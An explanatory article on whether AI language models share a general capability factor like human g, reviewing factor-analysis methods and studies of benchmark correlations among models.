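# Do AI models have a general intelligence factor like the human one?

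## Human g and how factor analysis finds it

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency with a general factor of intelligence, called g. AI models show a similar pattern on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that scores higher than others in mathematics usually scores higher in coding and reading too. Whether this similarity means that AI has intelligence in the human sense, as some people infer, depends on what g is in people and how much of the pattern the statistics would produce anyway.

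### The positive manifold in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a table of correlations among six measures of boys at a preparatory school: their standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and how finely they could tell two musical tones apart. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other.) All fifteen correlations were positive. As one might expect, classics and French correlated strongly, at 0.83, but classics also correlated at 0.66 with telling tones apart and at 0.63 with music. The lowest correlation, between telling tones apart and music, was 0.40.

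Spearman concluded that dissimilar kinds of intellectual work correlate only because they all draw, in different degrees, on some "common fundamental Function". He added "or group of Functions" in parentheses, and his own data gave him reason to. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the element common to the Latin pair correlated at only 0.86 with the element common to the French pair, so about a quarter of what each pair had in common was not shared with the other pair.

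Psychologists now call this all-positive pattern the positive manifold. In the earlier research that *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) uses as its human baseline, the average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. The largest single body of evidence comes from the psychologist John Carroll, who reanalyzed more than 400 data sets from the 20th century. He found a general component accounting for around 40% of the variance, sometimes more, in every one, including data from researchers who had reported no general factor (*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021). However, *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, notes that archived tables of intelligence-test correlations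 often contain low, zero or even negative entries, so the positive manifold is best read as a very strong tendency.

Tests with similar content correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. The standard model of this structure, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) hierarchy, has g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and many narrow skills at the bottom. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a recent meta-analysis, counts 17 broad abilities. They include fluid reasoning (solving new problems without learned methods), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned from schooling and culture) and short-term working memory.

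The joint name suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew, who worked with both Carroll and John Horn, recalls in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the label in 1999 for practical reasons. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but conceded that it might also be a mathematical artifact. McGrew therefore separates psychometric g, the factor the analysis produces, from theoretical g, the brain mechanism behind it. Researchers have measured only psychometric g. They do not know what the mechanism is, or whether there is a single one. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling account, in which tests correlate only because any two of them share some basic processes.

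### The factor model

Factor analysis starts from a simple equation for each person's score on each test:

score = mean + loading × factor + remainder

The mean is the group's average score on that test. The factor is the person's standing relative to everyone else, and it is the same number on every test. Each test has its own loading, which measures how strongly the test is related to the factor and is usually between 0 and 1 for ability tests. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, such as skill at that particular test, luck and measurement error.

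If the remainders on different tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Nobody observes the factor itself, so the software looks for loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. In Spearman's table, a single factor with loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French and 0.65 for music fits those subjects well. It predicts correlations of 0.84 between classics and French, 0.62 between classics and music, and 0.57 between French and music. The observed figures are 0.83, 0.63 and 0.57. The fit is a little worse for English and mathematics, where the loadings predict 0.60 and the boys' marks correlated at 0.64.

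Squaring a test's loading gives the proportion of its variance shared with the factor, which is 92% for classics and 42% for music. The average over the six measures is 63%, well above the 40 to 50% typical of modern test batteries. Spearman had only these six measures, and four of them were ordinary school subjects.

Average scores don't affect a factor analysis. Adding twenty points to everyone's score on every test would leave all the correlations unchanged. The analysis describes how people compare with others in the same sample, so a group of experts and a group of beginners would produce the same loadings if their scores varied in the same way.

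### Components and common factors

Two related procedures produce "first factors", and they give different numbers. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest possible variance. Because it uses the total variance, a component includes some of what is specific to each test, along with some measurement error. Common factor analysis fits the equation above to explain only what the tests share. The first component usually accounts for a larger share of the total variance than the general factor does. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which used four tests taken by thousands of British volunteers, the first component accounted for 55% of the total variance and the general factor for 40%.

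*What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* explains that when all tests correlate positively with each other (a positive manifold), every test must also correlate positively with the first component. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that g was a necessary product of the statistical method. Deary and colleagues call that incorrect, and they are right on the most important point, because the method turns positive correlations into a general component but does not make the correlations positive. Gould's suspicion is still a useful warning against reading too much into a general factor. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites evidence of dominant general factors in personality, job performance, leadership and physical ability. The general factor accounted for 40 to 50% of the variance in personality measures, compared with 41 to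 64% in cognitive ones. Large first factors are common in data about people, and few would call the one in personality questionnaires a kind of intelligence.

### Group factors and the bifactor model

One factor is rarely enough to explain the correlations among tests, because similar tests have something in common beyond the general factor. A group factor captures this. In a hierarchical model like CHC, tests load on broad abilities, which in turn load on g. In a bifactor model, every test loads directly on the general factor, some also load on a group factor, and the factors are uncorrelated.

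*On when a factor is a general factor* (Revelle and Wilt, 2012) uses an artificial battery of nine tests to show how general and group factors contribute to the correlations between tests. Every test has a loading of 0.5 on the general factor. The tests are divided into three groups of three, and each group has its own factor. The loadings on the group factor are 0.5 for tests in the first group, 0.4 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Two tests from different groups share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two tests from the first group also share a group factor, which adds another 0.5 × 0.5 and brings their correlation to 0.50.

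How big is the general factor in this battery? Several answers are correct:

- It accounts for 25% of the total variance, since 0.5 squared is 0.25 for every test.
- It accounts for 60% of the common variance, the part that any of the factors explains.
- It accounts for about 67% of the variance in the sum of all nine scores. Psychometricians call this figure omega hierarchical. It is high because the general part accumulates as the tests add up, while the group and specific parts partly cancel.

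The first principal component of the same nine tests would account for about 37% of the total variance. "The general factor explains two thirds" and "the general factor explains a quarter" could both describe the same data, so a variance share means little unless readers know what it is a share of.

### How many factors to keep

Each component has an eigenvalue, which is its variance measured in units of one test. With K tests the eigenvalues add up to K, so a component's eigenvalue divided by K is its share of the total variance. The oldest rule for choosing components, Kaiser's, keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should account for more variance than a single test. *Tutorial on principal component analysis, with applications in R* (2021) gives a three-variable example with eigenvalues of 1.74, 0.88 and 0.38. Kaiser's rule keeps only the first, whose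 share is 1.74 / 3, or 58%.

However, pure noise also passes this test, because in any finite sample some random columns of numbers will correlate by chance and push the leading eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis deals with this by generating many random data sets with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, and keeping only the real factors that are larger than their random counterparts. John Horn, the opponent of g, devised the method in 1965. It is more accurate than Kaiser's rule, but Ilić and Gignac cite simulations in which it picked the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. Neither rule shows what a factor is, so a single surviving factor could be an ability or anything else that moves all the scores together.

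### How the battery sets the size of the first component

Suppose that K tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value, r. Each row of the correlation table then holds a single 1 (the test with itself) and K − 1 copies of r, so every row adds up to 1 + (K − 1)r. Because the rows are all alike, the first component weights every test equally, and its eigenvalue is that row total. Dividing by K gives the component's share of the total variance:

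share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

*Graph of Graphs* (2023), a paper on statistical networks, restates this textbook result with a proof. With twelve tests, the share is 5.95 / 12, or 50%, when r = 0.45, which is about the human average. It is 9.03 / 12, or 75%, when r = 0.73, the average Ilić and Gignac found among AI benchmarks.

| Number of tests (K) | r = 0 | r = 0.45 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 82% |
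| 5 | 20% | 56% | 78% |
| 12 | 8% | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 46% | 73% |

The first principal component's share of the variance is inflated when there are few tests. Three tests that correlate at the human average give 63%, and three uncorrelated tests still give 33%, because each of the three components then explains a third of the variance. A common factor avoids this problem when every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. Each test's loading is then the square root of r, so the factor's share is r regardless of the number of tests.

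The formula also shows that the share adds little to the information already in the correlations. Revelle and Wilt list this share, the first eigenvalue divided by the number of tests, among the bad ways to estimate a general factor, because for positively correlated tests it only reflects the average correlation. In their simulations, it was too high when the true general factor was weak and too low when it was strong.

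Including similar tests also raises the share, and can raise it much more than using a short battery does. If four tests correlate with one another at 0.45, the first component explains 59% of the variance. Adding eight exact copies of one test raises that to 81%, although the copies add no new information about anybody. Real batteries also contain near-copies. In Ilić and Gignac's data, three composites of knowledge questions (ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts) correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99.

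Some of the highest figures for AI come from small sets of related benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance in data from 19 models on five benchmarks. By the formula, five tests reach 90% when they correlate at about 0.88. A hundred tests with the same correlation would still give 88%, so the high figure is due almost entirely to the high correlations rather than the small number of benchmarks. Two of the five benchmarks are mathematics tests and two more are academic multiple-choice tests, which is one reason to expect high correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten benchmarks, 156 models and a common factor method, and found one factor that explains 75% of the total variance.

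### What g says about a person

Psychologists derive human g from differences between people's scores. When they report that g accounts for 45% of the variance, they are describing the spread of scores in a group, not the share of any one person's thinking that is general. The same analysis of one person's scores over time can give quite different results.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, did carry it out. They had 101 young adults perform nine tasks of perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory on about 100 days each, over roughly six months. If g described how a single mind works, a person's good days on one task should be good days on the others, but mostly they were not. On an index that reaches 3 when all nine tasks load equally on the first dimension, the differences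 between people scored 2.93. The day-to-day differences within a person averaged 2.08, and only 1.06 after the team removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. The pattern also varied considerably between participants. With the trends removed, using the between-person correlations to predict a person's daily ups and downs worked no better for almost every task than guessing that person's average.

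As a description of differences between people, though, g holds up well. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had objected that a general factor is just the average of whatever abilities a battery happens to test, so each battery would have its own g. Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2004, and again in a later study, by correlating the general factors from several batteries taken by the same people. For most batteries the correlations ran from 0.95 to 1.00. They were as low as 0.79 for the Cattell Culture Fair test, which consists entirely of matrix puzzles, and the team attributed the lower figures to that narrow content. Some critics reply that a correlation below 1 still doesn't make the factors identical. Even so, large and varied batteries rank people in nearly the same order, which is strong evidence against Thurstone's objection but much weaker evidence about narrow batteries.

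Human g also predicts outcomes outside testing. Deary and colleagues report that scores at about age 11 correlate at up to 0.8 with results in national school examinations at 16. Correlations with performance at work are moderate, and somewhat higher in complex jobs. An advantage of 15 IQ points in youth is associated with a 20 to 25% lower risk of death and of several major illnesses over the following decades, though the correlation is small, between 0.15 and 0.2. Scores are also stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between tests taken at 11 and at about 80. Psychologists take g seriously largely because of this evidence, which factor analysis could not have provided.

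### Carrying the method over to AI

To run the same analysis on AI, researchers use a table in which each row is a model instead of a person and each column is a benchmark instead of a test. The calculation is then identical.

Substituting AI models for people takes some judgment because many models are lightly altered copies of others, whereas people are separate individuals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries from a public repository of language-model results, downloaded in March 2024, and cut them to 591 by clustering near-duplicates and discarding models with similar names and the same size. They repeated the analysis on two larger samples with looser filtering rules and got similar results.

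They also had to decide what the benchmarks measured, so they sorted twelve tests into four CHC abilities by content. The correlations did not fit these groups very well. They put HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short scene, under fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 with a quantitative reasoning test in the same group, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a sentence-completion test they had put under reading and writing. Applying labels from human psychology to benchmarks does not establish measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two populations.

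All the correlations among the twelve tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99. The planned hierarchical model, with four broad abilities under a general one, failed because it gave impossible negative variances for two of the abilities. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly and a two-factor model was not much better. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model with a general factor, one group factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of tests whose overlap the factors could not fully explain. In that model the general factor accounts for 66% of the total variance. The equal-correlation formula gives 75% for the same average correlation, because a first component also includes variance that the bifactor model assigns to the group factor, the extra links and the individual tests. The human figure of 40 to 50% is lower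 than either, but it comes from batteries that usually include spatial tasks, and none of the twelve AI tests was spatial.

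## The view that AI models share one strong general factor

Some researchers think that AI models differ mainly in one general ability, which most benchmarks measure under different names. Their best argument is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and that this pattern recurs in very different data. It appeared in 2023 among open models answering exam questions, and in 2026 among commercial models that write software, search the web and do financial research. Both times, the first factor accounted for a larger share of the differences between models than g usually does between people.

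### The first estimate

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. The models had between 1 million and 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Most of the tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing earns about 25% on these questions, and many models did no better on the harder subjects, so Ilić kept only the tests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. That left 22 tests, 19 of them from MMLU.

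The tests correlated at 0.84 on average, and the first common factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Parallel analysis suggested keeping a second factor, but Ilić rejected it. The two factors correlated at 0.8, and adding the second raised the explained variance only to 87%. The second was the main factor for just one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA also had the lowest loading on the general factor, at 0.57, while most other tests loaded above 0.9.

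Ilić repeated the analysis on GLUE, an older set of ten short language-understanding tasks, with results from 88 models. The average correlation was again 0.84, and the factor again accounted for 85% of the total variance.

To address Thurstone's objection that every battery might have its own g, Ilić randomly drew two separate sets of ten tests and compared the models' general factor scores on each, repeating this 100 times. The scores correlated at 0.99 on average, as high as the best results for human batteries. This check was easier to pass than the human one, though, because both sets consisted mostly of MMLU subjects, whereas the human batteries came from different test makers.

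Ilić expected to find a hierarchy like the human one but didn't. That counts as evidence for a single general ability, but we would also expect it when nearly every test in the battery is a multiple-choice exam.

### A stricter analysis

In their 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac were more careful about the models and tests, and they found a smaller general factor, which accounted for 66% of the total variance. Omega hierarchical, the factor's share of the variance in the models' total scores, was 0.94, compared with the middle to high 0.80s usually found in humans. Ranking models by total score is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by the general factor, which is the practical argument for giving each model a single overall score.

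The loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, with the highest for a mathematics composite of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions. Arithmetic is also among the best indicators of g in people, although Ilić and Gignac had no picture-based reasoning puzzles to compare with the mathematics composite.

The weakest part of the study is how the researchers arrived at their model. They turned to the bifactor model only after their planned one had failed. They added two of its three extra links after noticing very high correlations between particular tests, and the third based on the software's diagnostics. Even then, one measure of misfit was 0.089, above their limit of 0.08, but they accepted the model because another measure was good. Because they adjusted the model to fit this data set, its fit is not an independent test, and the evidence for a single knowledge-and-reading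 factor is fairly weak. The evidence for a large general factor doesn't depend on these choices, because the correlations between tests were already high.

Size was the only characteristic outside the tests that they could compare with the factor. Among 577 models, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, or 0.62 using ranks. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, leveled off until about 20 billion, and climbed slowly from 30 billion on. The knowledge-and-reading factor correlated much less with size, at 0.11, or 0.42 using ranks. So the general factor is related to something real about the models. This evidence differs in kind from human g's correlations with school results and health, because those are outcomes, whereas developers choose a model's size in advance.

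### Near-duplicates and tests from one source

A common objection to the leaderboard studies is that many of the "models" are the same model with a little extra training. Ilić printed the scores of 25 randomly chosen models, and three of their names include Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Such copies affect the correlations when some models have many more of them than others, because the analysis then mostly compares a few popular families. Including every model ten times would make the sample look much larger than it is, but it would not change the correlations.

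Ilić and Gignac's strict filtering made little difference to their results, so near-duplicates probably didn't create the general factor. Some of the 591 remaining models may still have shared a base model despite their unrelated names, so the number of separate cases is probably lower.

The tests could also correlate because most of them share a source. Nine of the twelve in the 2024 study use MMLU questions, and the other three are HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. If a common source explained the correlations, they should drop when one test comes from MMLU and the other doesn't, but the published correlations average 0.74 between two MMLU tests and 0.71 between an MMLU test and one of the others. GSM8K, where a model has to produce a number instead of choosing an option, correlates with the nine MMLU tests at 0.69 on average. The GLUE result is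 also evidence against this explanation, since GLUE contains no MMLU questions.

The objection is more convincing against the claim that the AI factor is stronger than human g. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the lack of spatial tests may have inflated their general factor. They reply that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, the standard adult IQ tests, correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

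However, measurement error also lowers the human figures. A test's reliability is the proportion of the variance in its scores that is not error. If two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by that reliability estimates what the correlation would be without error. The AI tests have a median reliability of 0.97, partly because models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. The Wechsler manual gives an average of 0.88 for its subtests, and Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic.

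For the AI tests, the correction raises the average correlation only from 0.73 to 0.75. For people, using the lower reliabilities, it raises the usual range from 0.45–0.50 to 0.56–0.67, which closes nearly half of the gap with the AI tests. For the Wechsler verbal subtests, it gives values from 0.63 to 0.80, depending on which reliability is right. The AI figure is inside that range, so the correlations among AI benchmarks may be no higher than those among human verbal tests.

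### General intelligence as a pattern of correlations

A strong general factor would be evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a definition proposed by Gignac and Szodorai (2024) in *Defining intelligence*. Computer scientists usually use "general intelligence" to mean a level of ability, most often the human level. Gignac and Szodorai argue that they should instead use the term as psychologists do, so that AGI would mean the variance that AI systems' performances share.

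Because g describes differences between people, testing a single system, however capable, could not establish AGI in this sense. A group of weak systems could provide evidence of it. The models in Ilić's 2023 sample averaged 31% on college mathematics, where guessing scores 25%, yet the sample's results showed one of the strongest general factors on record.

The proposal is consistent and keeps two different claims apart, but it would be confusing in practice. Most people who ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived want to know what a system can do, which a correlation doesn't measure. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than AGI because they held that true AGI should show up across both verbal and spatial tests.

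They also left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve new goals, so a test measures intelligence only if the test-taker hasn't practiced for the test. Achievement is what someone has learned through instruction or practice. They describe two students who practiced repeating strings of digits for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, compared with about seven for a typical adult. In other research, practice with digits didn't improve memory for letters, so the students' scores reflected training rather than a better memory in general.

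AI developers often train models on the kind of material that the benchmarks contain, so Gignac and Szodorai conclude that there is more evidence of artificial achievement than of artificial intelligence. The 2024 factor study describes the question as unclear, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* attributes the same conclusion to that study and expands the study's abbreviation, AGA, as "Artificial General Achievement".

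A factor analysis can't show whether a general factor reflects general ability or what the models learned in training, because scores on learned material also correlate, as the school marks in Spearman's table did. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need tasks that no model had trained on.

### Newer models and wider benchmarks

The leaderboard studies are out of date, because the models they covered were far weaker than current ones and most of their tests are too easy to distinguish today's best systems. More recent analyses cover a wider range of tasks.

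The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database, which include results for models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI swaps the last two figures in one paragraph of its write-up, probably by mistake.

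The correlations within and across categories differ only slightly, whereas those across categories should be much lower if mathematics, coding and reasoning were largely separate abilities. Epoch AI did not run a factor analysis, but if 15 benchmarks all correlated at 0.73, the first principal component would explain about 75% of the total variance. Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to justify combining them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

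*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest set of tasks. It reports results for eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 54 benchmarks, in fields including software engineering, law, finance, medicine, biology and computer security. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands, edit files and use tools over many steps. An agent needs a harness, which is software that passes on the model's commands and returns the results. Shi and colleagues ran every model twice, once with a shared harness, Terminus-2, and once with its own developer's harness, such as Claude Code for the Claude models.

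When all the models ran on Terminus-2, the first component accounted for 73.7% of the total variance, close to the 71% that an earlier study, BenchPress, found for models without a harness. When Shi and colleagues analyzed all 16 combinations of model and harness together, the first component fell to 67.1%. A second component, which accounted for 10.1%, separated the eight runs on Terminus-2 from the eight on the developers' harnesses with no overlap.

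This second component reflects differences between harnesses rather than another ability of the models, since the same eight models are on both sides of it. It does affect how well the agents perform, and a study that mixed harnesses without recording them could easily mistake it for another ability of the models. Its effect is fairly small. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst harnesses was 9 percentage points, compared with 45 for the models.

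Shi and colleagues also looked for benchmarks that measure something the others don't. They started with the one least related to the rest and kept adding whichever benchmark was least correlated with those already chosen. After 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. They conclude that most of the suite is redundant. The 12 distinct benchmarks could also be seen as evidence against a single ability, though some of them probably look distinct by chance, because there are so few models and the first one chosen, CodePDE, has only five tasks.

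The general factor looks much weaker in individual tasks. When Shi and colleagues analyzed 5,896 tasks instead of 54 benchmark scores, the first component explained only 32% of the total variance. Whether a model solves a particular task depends on details of that task and partly on luck, and these effects mostly cancel out in an average over a hundred tasks. Summing Revelle and Wilt's nine artificial tests has the same effect. The general factor is therefore good for predicting how models rank on whole benchmarks, but much worse for predicting which tasks a given model will solve.

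### The 95% figure

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent figure in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. They tested ten models on 23 tasks with 48,662 questions in total, and the first component explained 95.25% of the variance. They conclude that most of the tasks separate stronger from weaker models in the same way.

The number probably reflects which tasks are hard for all the models, not a general ability they share. With models as rows and tasks as columns, a factor analysis tests whether the tasks rank the models alike. Berriche and colleagues describe a table with 23 rows and 10 columns, which they standardized by column. If the columns are the models, as this suggests, the analysis tests whether the same tasks are hard for every model. They clearly are, since every model scored between 78% and 95% on one set of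 multiple-choice tasks, while none scored above 9% on a task about identifying attack techniques. Differences that large between tasks would produce a huge first component even if the models had no general ability in common.

The audit's other results support this reading, and the 95% figure should not count as a replication. In the usual kind of analysis, the first component would explain 95% of the variance in 23 tasks only if the tasks correlated at about 0.95 on average. Two pairs of tasks that test almost the same skill had rank agreements of only 0.24 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the audit's corrected scores, the MMLU security questions and a task about choosing mitigations correlate at only 0.37 across the ten models.

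The audit's findings about scoring errors are more useful. On a benchmark called CyberMetric, the instructions contained a placeholder for the answer, and the model Gemma-4 scored 4% because it copied the placeholder instead of replacing it with a letter. When Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder and standardized the scoring, it scored 95%. Gemma-4 also rose from 34% to 87% on a second benchmark and from 10% to 78% on a third. In a factor analysis of the original scores, it would have looked like a model with low general ability, when much of its problem was the format of its answers. Anything that lowers a model's scores on many benchmarks at once adds to the general factor, even if it is unrelated to ability.

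### Very small samples

Several of the recent analyses use fewer than 20 models, and a small table produces a large first component even when it contains only noise. With four models, only three components are possible once the averages are removed, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance. In practice it accounts for much more, because some of the columns will correlate by chance. The table below compares four published results with approximate values for random tables of the same shape. The first two results are from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and the other two are from Shi and colleagues.

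| Models | Benchmarks | First component, share of total variance | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 64% | about 60% |
| 19 | 5 | 90% | about 35% |
| 8, common harness | 54 | 74% | about 23% |
| 8, each with two harnesses | 54 | 67% | about 14% |

The 64% is for models released since September 2024. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares it with 92% for eight models from the year before March 2024. But the 64% is hardly different from what noise would produce, so it is not evidence that the general factor has weakened, and the paper itself says that four models are too few to confirm a change in structure. The other three results are far above what chance would produce.

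Epoch AI's correlations have a similar weakness, since some are based on only five models. With so few, two unrelated benchmarks will have a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15, so a single such correlation is weak evidence. But chance would scatter more than a hundred of them around zero, so it can't explain a median of 0.73.

How researchers choose the models is a bigger problem than chance. Shi and colleagues deliberately included models of different ability, from the small GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a wide range will produce high correlations between almost any benchmarks, just as testing ten-year-olds alongside adults would. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, in which one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025 and another covers only models released since December 2024. The correlations would probably be lower if researchers compared only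 the best models released within a few months of each other.

The best estimates of the general factor's size come from the larger samples. Ilić and Gignac found 66%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found 75% across 156 models. The earlier estimate of 85% is probably too high, because it comes from unfiltered models and very similar tests. The small studies can't improve on these estimates, but the Harbor results show that the pattern extends well beyond exam questions.

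## The view that AI capability has several dimensions

A general factor that explains 66 or 75% of the total variance between models leaves a quarter to a third unexplained. Measurement error and the quirks of single benchmarks account for some of this. The rest may come from narrower abilities that a few benchmarks share. Researchers who looked for such abilities have found different numbers of them.

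Even people who give each model a single score usually treat it as an approximation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for producing such scores, but acknowledges that one model could be better at coding while another is better with images. It also cites a second component, found in nearly the same data, that separates coding from vision and mathematics. The disagreement is over how many such dimensions there are and whether they are abilities at all.

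### Three factors in early language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT. These models are long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The scores came from 27 tasks in HELM, a public suite of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, well below the 0.73 and 0.84 in the leaderboard studies.

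The team chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which looks for the point where adding more no longer improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This gave three factors, which together explained 82% of the total variance. The first was comprehension, used in tasks such as answering questions about a passage or summarizing a news article. The second was reasoning, used in tasks such as mathematical word problems and pattern puzzles. The third was core language modeling, or how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text.

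Burnell and colleagues concluded that the models' capabilities "are not monolithic", but the three factors they found are correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling, and reasoning correlated at 0.22 with language modeling. A single general factor could produce these correlations if its loadings were 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modeling, since 0.51 × 0.43 = 0.22. Comprehension would then be the general factor. The correlations are too uncertain to establish this, because the 95% interval for the lowest one runs from −0.14 to 0.53. Still, finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one. The average correlation among the 27 tasks was 0.56, which means that the first principal component explains at least 58% of the total variance, more than is typical in people.

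This study's best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to do what users ask. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modeling (−0.50). If models differed in only one ability, the tuned models should have scored higher on both or lower on both.

However, a few unusual models strongly influenced these factors. Two versions of the largest InstructGPT model scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on reasoning, and only one of the other 27 models scored above 0.7. Those two scores account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning factor. On language modeling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored 4 standard deviations below average and accounts for 56% of that factor's variance. The reasoning factor therefore mostly separates one OpenAI model from the rest, and it could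 reflect anything distinctive about how OpenAI trained that model.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the three-factor model also fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one with no correlations, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. They again found three factors, with much the same tasks in each. This makes a mistake in the calculation unlikely, but both analyses used the same 29 language models, so the second doesn't remove the influence of InstructGPT.

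### Eight factors in a wider set of tasks

A larger and more varied study found more factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarization, medical and legal questions, dialogue, and spotting toxic comments. Most were open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the rest were commercial models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini. The team kept eight factors and named them after the tasks with the highest loadings:

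- general language understanding
- fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- reading and summarizing long documents
- truthful instruction-following
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgment
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

The eight factors were stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, each factor's direction changed by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out any one task changed it by at most 2.4 degrees. When they used only six or seven factors, some of the skills merged or disappeared. The original eight remained when they used nine or ten, though they shifted by up to 26 degrees.

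Stability shows that the pattern doesn't depend on a handful of models or tasks. Whether the factors are the skills they are named after is a separate question, and there are several reasons for doubt:

- Some factors are weak. The highest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance in the task that represents it best.
- Some rankings are strange. The top models on graduate-level reasoning are Claude 3.5 Haiku and Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model that few people would choose for graduate-level science.
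- The factors partly sort tasks by format and difficulty. Tasks where a model picks a label mostly fall on three of the factors, and tasks where it writes text on three others. Easy tasks end up together on the first factor, whatever their subject.

The team also compared its results with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. For the 13 models in both data sets, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with about 0.86 for the plain average of the task scores. Maimon and colleagues attribute the higher figure to a few tasks that resemble Arena conversations. That is plausible, but the comparison still gives no reason to prefer the skill scores.

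The eight factors fit newer models less well. When the team left out one model at a time and estimated its scores from 12 of the tasks, the average squared error was about 0.10. When they built the factors from 48 earlier models and applied them to newer ones, the error was between 0.32 and 0.42. The team concludes that the newer models have changed within the same set of skills instead of developing new ones. An error three to four times as large supports that only weakly, and could equally mean that the older factors miss something about the newer models.

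### Why the number of factors varies

The analyses that disagree on the number of factors also used different models, different tests and different rules for when to stop:

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
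| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

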